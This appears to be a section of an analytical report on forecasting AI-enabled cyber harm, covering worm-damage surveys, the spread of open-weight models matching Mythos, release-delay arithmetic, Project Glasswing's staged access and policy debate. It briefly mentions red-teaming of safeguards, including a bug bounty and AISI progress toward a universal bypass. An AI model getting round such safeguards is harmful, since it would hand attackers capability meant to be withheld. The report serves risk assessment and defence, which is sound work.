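In a GovAI report, John Halstead and Luca Righetti used paired questions to estimate the damage from AI-enabled worms. Worms are malicious programs that spread by themselves, and the report covers those that destroy or lock up data. The two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck in 2017, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that they caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. Worse versions could plausibly have cost about $100 billion.

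They identify one main bottleneck, which is developing what they call elite exploits: attacks on widely used software that give the attacker extensive control and work without any mistake by the victim. Most of the experts they consulted agreed that developing them is much harder than the rest of the work, often by a factor of ten or more.

A leak in April 2017 provides an unusually good test of that claim. A group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both worms used them within two months. Since the attackers could do everything else so quickly, the lack of an exploit had probably been holding them back. Willingness seems to be less of an obstacle, because individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when doing so was easier.

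The pilot survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. For one question, respondents had to assume no further improvement in AI. For the other, they had to assume that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. Respondents also had to assume that the models were open-weight and had no safeguards.

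| | Effect of the assumed capability |
|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 | Roughly tripled |
| Expected damage from all such worms in 2026 | Rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |
| Expected damage from the first major worm, in the report's risk model | Rose by about $1 billion to $10 billion a year |

The last row is lower partly because it counts only the first attack. If expected damage is $1 billion to $10 billion a year, acquiring the capability three months sooner would add $250 million to $2.5 billion. Halstead and Righetti treat all their figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates. The respondents broadly agreed at that level, but they had read an interim version of the report, which makes their agreement with it less reassuring. The respondents disagreed substantially about how willing states would be to release such worms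 and how capable mid-level attackers are.

Respondents also considered two alternatives to an unrestricted release. The median respondent thought that keeping the model closed with safeguards would reduce the risk, and so would giving vetted defenders a four-month head start. Several doubted that four months would be enough.

The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that both dates "now appear conservative". They didn't think AI had reached that level when they wrote, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they found it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it.

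Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and refused none of the tasks. The forecasting question's threshold may therefore have been met in 2026, three to five years earlier than the median forecasts. But the question defined the event as the result of a study with human hackers, and an AI model's success on a simulated network doesn't show what moderately skilled people could achieve with the model in three months.

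### Using language models as experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so SaferAI mostly used simulated experts. For ransomware against small firms, it had estimates from both human and simulated experts. The human experts answered in two rounds and discussed their disagreements in between. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets people learn from each other before they commit to an answer.

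The simulated experts' answers were close to the human experts' for probabilities, such as the chance that a step succeeds, but often much lower for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. The human experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities. This is understandable because a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, whereas one person can think AI will double the number of attackers and another that it will multiply it by fifty.

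The gap in total risk widened as the assumed AI became more capable. The simulated experts were also more certain than the humans, especially about the most capable AI. Their confidence about that AI deserves little weight because nobody has much evidence about such systems, and answers from several personas of one language model probably share most of their errors. If the correlation between those errors is 0.9, ten simulated experts provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

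The humans may have overestimated the quantities, and no outcome has yet shown whether they did. Language models may still be useful for filling in probabilities that a human expert then checks, as one did for SaferAI. But the number of attackers can dominate the total, and using a model instead of people to estimate it removes much of the disagreement that an analyst most needs to see.

### When would open models match Mythos?

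Forecasts about open-weight models had short horizons, so events have already tested several of them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor said open-weight models would catch up in "something like six months", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. That forecast covered companies whether or not they publish their weights, though people often quote it as a forecast about open models.

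In SC Media's July article *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Srinivas Mukkamala, head of the security company Securin, said, "What's frontier this month is open-weight in a few weeks." Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said in the same article that no open model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits.

Whether these forecasts were right depends on what counts as a match. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack The Last Ones in July, three to four months after Mythos Preview first did so. If one success counts as a match, Stamos was too cautious. But Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall on a test of writing exploits, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Few people would call that a match, so the result supports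 Dennison.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better candidate because it performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The table uses that result and counts from November, when the weights were published.

| Forecast | Made in | Implied date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos: open models catch up in about six months | April 2026 | October 2026 | About a month too early |
| Anthropic: many other companies within 6 to 12 months | June 2026 | December 2026 to June 2027 | One open model arrived before December; "many" is still unsettled |
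| Mukkamala: open-weight in a few weeks | July 2026 | August 2026 | Months too early |

Stamos's forecast did well, but a simple rule would have done well too. Adding AISI's July estimate of the lag (4 to 7 months) to the April release of Mythos Preview gives August to November. AISI had warned against using its estimate this way, so the rule may have worked partly by luck.

A forecast without a probability is also hard to score. The usual measure for one with a probability is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. In June, a prediction market reproduced on the site Mantic gave a 90 per cent chance that a widely available system would have cyber skills comparable to those of Mythos by the end of 2026. That forecast will score 0.01 if the market resolves to yes and 0.81 if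 it resolves to no.

Even a nearly perfect score would provide little information about open models, because the market's rules also counted commercial systems that customers can use but not download. The rules relied on wide recognition by experts and did not name a test.

Martin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre forecasts open models will probably match today's best closed ones in 2027. This forecast is easier to check. AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, would be a reasonable test because GPT-6.2 Astra has solved it and Kimi K3.1 Pro has not. Anyone who wants to score the forecast fairly should decide now how many successes in ten attempts will count.

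## Deciding whether to delay or restrict a tool

Holding a tool back has a cost every month, because people who would have used it for good purposes have to wait, and some of those people are defenders. A delay is worthwhile only if the harm it avoids is greater than the benefits it gives up:

net value of a delay = r × D × (reduction in expected exposure) − benefits lost while waiting

As before, r is the attack rate and D is the average damage per attack. If the delay also holds up defenders, it lengthens the exposure window, so their loss belongs in the exposure term. The last term covers the loss to everyone else.

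### Finishing the invented case

Suppose the developer can delay the tool so that it reaches the criminal group later than month 6, while defenders still expect to be ready in month 25. The table uses the earlier assumptions of a 2 per cent yearly attack rate, $50 billion of damage per attack, and a 12-month standard deviation for the gap between the two sides.

| Delay | Tool reaches the group | Attackers' date | Time gained | Expected harm avoided |
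|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | Month 21 | None | None |
| 3 months | Month 9 | Month 21 | None | None |
| 6 months | Month 12 | Month 21 | None | None |
| 9 months | Month 15 | Month 23.25 | 2.25 months | $112 million |
| 10 months | Month 16 | Month 24 | 3 months | $146 million |

A three-month delay doesn't slow the group, because the tool still arrives before Stage 2 begins in month 12. With a nine-month delay, the group gets the tool after doing three of Stage 2's four months of work. The group then finishes Stage 2 in about a week and needs eight more months for Stages 3 and 4.

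The nine-month delay is worthwhile only if the lost benefits are less than about $12 million a month. The limit for a ten-month delay is higher, at $14.6 million a month, because the first six months of any delay achieve nothing. In this case the developer should either wait the full ten months or release the tool at once.

A real developer wouldn't know how far the group had got. A group that was ready for Stage 2 in month 6 would lose the same 2.25 months from a delay of only three months. With many groups at different stages, even a short delay would slow some of them.

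The defenders may also have planned to use the tool. If the nine-month delay pushes their date back by 2.25 months, to month 27.25, the average gap is still four months, so the delay doesn't reduce expected harm. If their date slips by three months, the delay adds about $40 million of expected harm, not counting the other lost benefits. The developer can avoid this by giving defenders the tool on time and making everyone else wait, which is called staged access.

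### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried staged access with Claude Mythos Preview. It gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic started Project Glasswing because it expected capabilities like the model's to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It did not release the model publicly because it had not yet developed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

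| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access for the first partners |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations join, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access after a US government order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 21 August | Business customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5 |
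| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |

The public therefore waited nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recalls that Anthropic had made wider access depend on those safeguards. That condition concerns the developer's readiness, not the defenders'. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have robust enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. One week later, it called its new safeguards robust enough for general release. The work may well have been nearly finished on 2 June, but outsiders had little way of checking.

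The June interruption was unrelated to the original plan. DW reports that the US government cited national security and also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

#### What the partners found

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't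 check either total, and neither shows how many flaws the partners fixed.

Open-source software is easier to follow. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November, covering flaws of every severity.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models suggested a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
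| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

(More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside review, so some are probably false alarms.)

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The number of fixes had reached 421 by early September and was growing by roughly 100 a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to work through the remaining reports, even if no more arrived. In the spring, some had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

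#### The critics' count

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 added since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference between 217 and 629 to two ways of counting. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's list of disclosures, while the 629 include every fix that Anthropic knows maintainers have released. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that neither figure includes fixes companies make quietly in their own products.

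VulnCheck's second argument, that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, would matter more for timing. Its evidence is that the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in two months. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise shows poor bookkeeping and is little evidence of rediscovery. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier VulnCheck analysis, provides better evidence because it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

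Garrity also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, but the maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings, so headline counts of serious flaws based on the model's own ratings are probably too high. Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

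#### What the head start achieved

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That could mean defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers had no use for them. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of all flaws, so the figure is weak evidence for either explanation.

The length of the head start depends on which rival tool counts as ending it. Within three weeks, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking skills and its own safeguards. An attacker who needed a model without safeguards had to wait about seven months, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

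Even nine weeks was probably valuable for companies such as Mozilla, which write their own fixes and send them out automatically. Volunteer maintainers got much less out of seven months because they had too few people to check reports and write fixes, so more time alone would not have helped them much. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, including work on patches.

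### General, staged and open release

With a general release, anyone can use the tool, but the developer keeps control of it. Fable 5 passes requests about hacking to a weaker model, and Anthropic says its safeguards are triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Some users were affected much more than that average suggests, because at launch the safeguards caught most requests about biology and chemistry. Attackers also keep looking for ways around the safeguards. Testers found no universal way past them in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

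Staged access loses more of the ordinary benefits and relies on vetting. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic tested two of its October access levels on 50 hacking tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked 46 tasks at the level for purely defensive work and none at the level for teams that carry out authorised attacks. At the second level, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards, so protection there depends entirely on Anthropic having judged the teams correctly.

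Each extra partner also adds another way access could leak. If each organisation had a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak each month (an invented figure), the monthly chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent with 50 partners and 18 per cent with 200. Anthropic lowered that risk in August by offering products that return only a patch or an alert, so users never give the model instructions directly.

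*Beyond Glasswing* (2026), by the AI policy researchers Ee and Kraprayoon, notes two other drawbacks: secrecy makes a developer's claims hard to verify, and restricted access divides organisations into haves and have-nots. The first partners were mostly large American firms, while hospitals and water companies often lack the staff to use such a model even if they get it.

Open release gives defenders the most freedom. Even those whom no company would vet can use the tool, and all of them can run it privately. But attackers get it the same day and can remove its safeguards, and nobody can take it back.

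A developer can estimate the value of being able to withdraw a tool after release. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the tool will cause $100 million of harm a month. If the developer can notice this and withdraw the tool after two months, the expected harm is $20 million. If the weights are public and defenders need 24 months to adapt, the expected harm is $240 million. The ability to withdraw the tool is worth less once an equally capable open model exists, because withdrawal would then achieve little.

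### How long can restriction last?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose lasting restrictions to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments try to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from them. Governments would track advanced chips, and developers would guard their models' weights and build in safeguards.

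Their proposal depends on controls keeping the spread lag long, preferably for years. In recent measurements, open models were only four to seven months behind on hacking. However, several developers were publishing their weights freely at the time, so the measurements don't show how long the lag would be if governments stopped this. The falling cost of training, which Toner emphasises, is a bigger problem for the proposal.

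Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take nearly the opposite view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think restriction can gain a few months at most, and that making it last would require ever more intrusive controls, such as licences for new models and limits on open weights. They would put resilience first by paying people to report flaws, testing the defences of schools and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that tools which find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years and have mainly helped defenders.

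This position holds only if the spread lag is short and defenders will act. There is good evidence for the first condition and less for the second. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of funding and coordinating defensive work, and that earlier changes of this kind were painful. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

Ee and Kraprayoon, like Toner, want short delays that defenders use to prepare. They compare a delay without preparation to China's experience of Covid-19, when two years of relative safety ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people were effectively vaccinated. They want governments to choose which defenders to help first, turn models into tools that a hospital can run, and send engineers to install them. On this view, the value of a delay depends mainly on how much defensive work gets done each month,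 and the open-source figures from Project Glasswing suggest that it can be very little.

The time defenders need also varies by field. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, think a few weeks may have been enough for companies to patch their own software, whereas vaccines and stockpiles of equipment take far longer. A delay of a few months could therefore let defenders finish patching software but barely start on vaccines and stockpiles, so in biology the work has to begin before the dangerous model exists.

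The disagreement is partly about cost, since a month gained by defenders is worth as much as a month lost by attackers. In the invented case, a nine-month delay gains 2.25 months. If the tool's benefits are worth $20 million a month, the delay costs $180 million. If $50 million of extra staff and testing would bring the defenders' date forward by the same 2.25 months, the developer should release the tool and somebody should pay for the staff and testing. But a developer can delay a release by itself, while the better option may need money that a government has not agreed to spend.

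### When a rival releases first

A delay achieves less if a rival releases a similar tool. If the group could get an equally good unprotected tool elsewhere by month 12, holding this one back for nine months would not change when the group acquired the capability. A 60 per cent chance of such a release would reduce the expected harm avoided from $112 million to about $45 million.

Some companies build this reasoning into their safety rules. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) quotes thresholds set by the Forum's members. Amazon's threshold counts only help that goes "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so a strong open model from any company raises the level of skill that a later model must exceed before Amazon's rule applies. One of Meta's thresholds covers AI that can find and exploit serious flaws before defenders can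 find and patch them, so it also depends on how fast defenders work. The clauses described earlier, which let a company adjust its safeguards after a rival's release, follow similar logic.

A rival's tool is a reason for a company to release its own only if the rival's is already available, equally capable and no better protected. Otherwise, two developers who each expect the other to release within months may both release now because of that expectation, giving attackers tools they would not have had if both had waited. A careful rule would require test results from the rival's actual model and apply only to the capabilities on which the two models match.

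Even without clauses about rivals, small increases in expected harm can add up across companies and over time. Suppose every developer may release any model that adds less than $50 million of expected harm, and ten developers each release four models a year that add $40 million each. Every release complies, but together they add $1.6 billion a year. The true total would be lower if the models gave the same attackers the same help, but no company could work out the total from its own assessment alone. The Frontier Model Forum lists cumulative uplift among its open questions. A limit on the yearly total, measured against a fixed baseline, would work better than a limit on each release, though somebody would have to divide the total among competitors.

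### Checking someone else's estimate

1. Which actor is the estimate about, what task must they complete, and how reliably?
2. What is the comparison world, and does it stay fixed when new models appear?
3. Did anyone measure the speed-up with people like the actor, and did they count those who ran out of time?
4. Does the tool speed up a stage that holds up the whole project, and does it arrive before that stage begins?
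5. When could attackers get a version without safeguards, from this developer or any other?
6. When will defenders be ready, and would restricting the tool slow them down?
7. Does the estimate give both the difference and the ratio, with a range for each?
8. Would the decision change if the attack rate were ten times higher or lower?
9. Does whoever made the estimate sell the tool, a rival tool or a defence against it?
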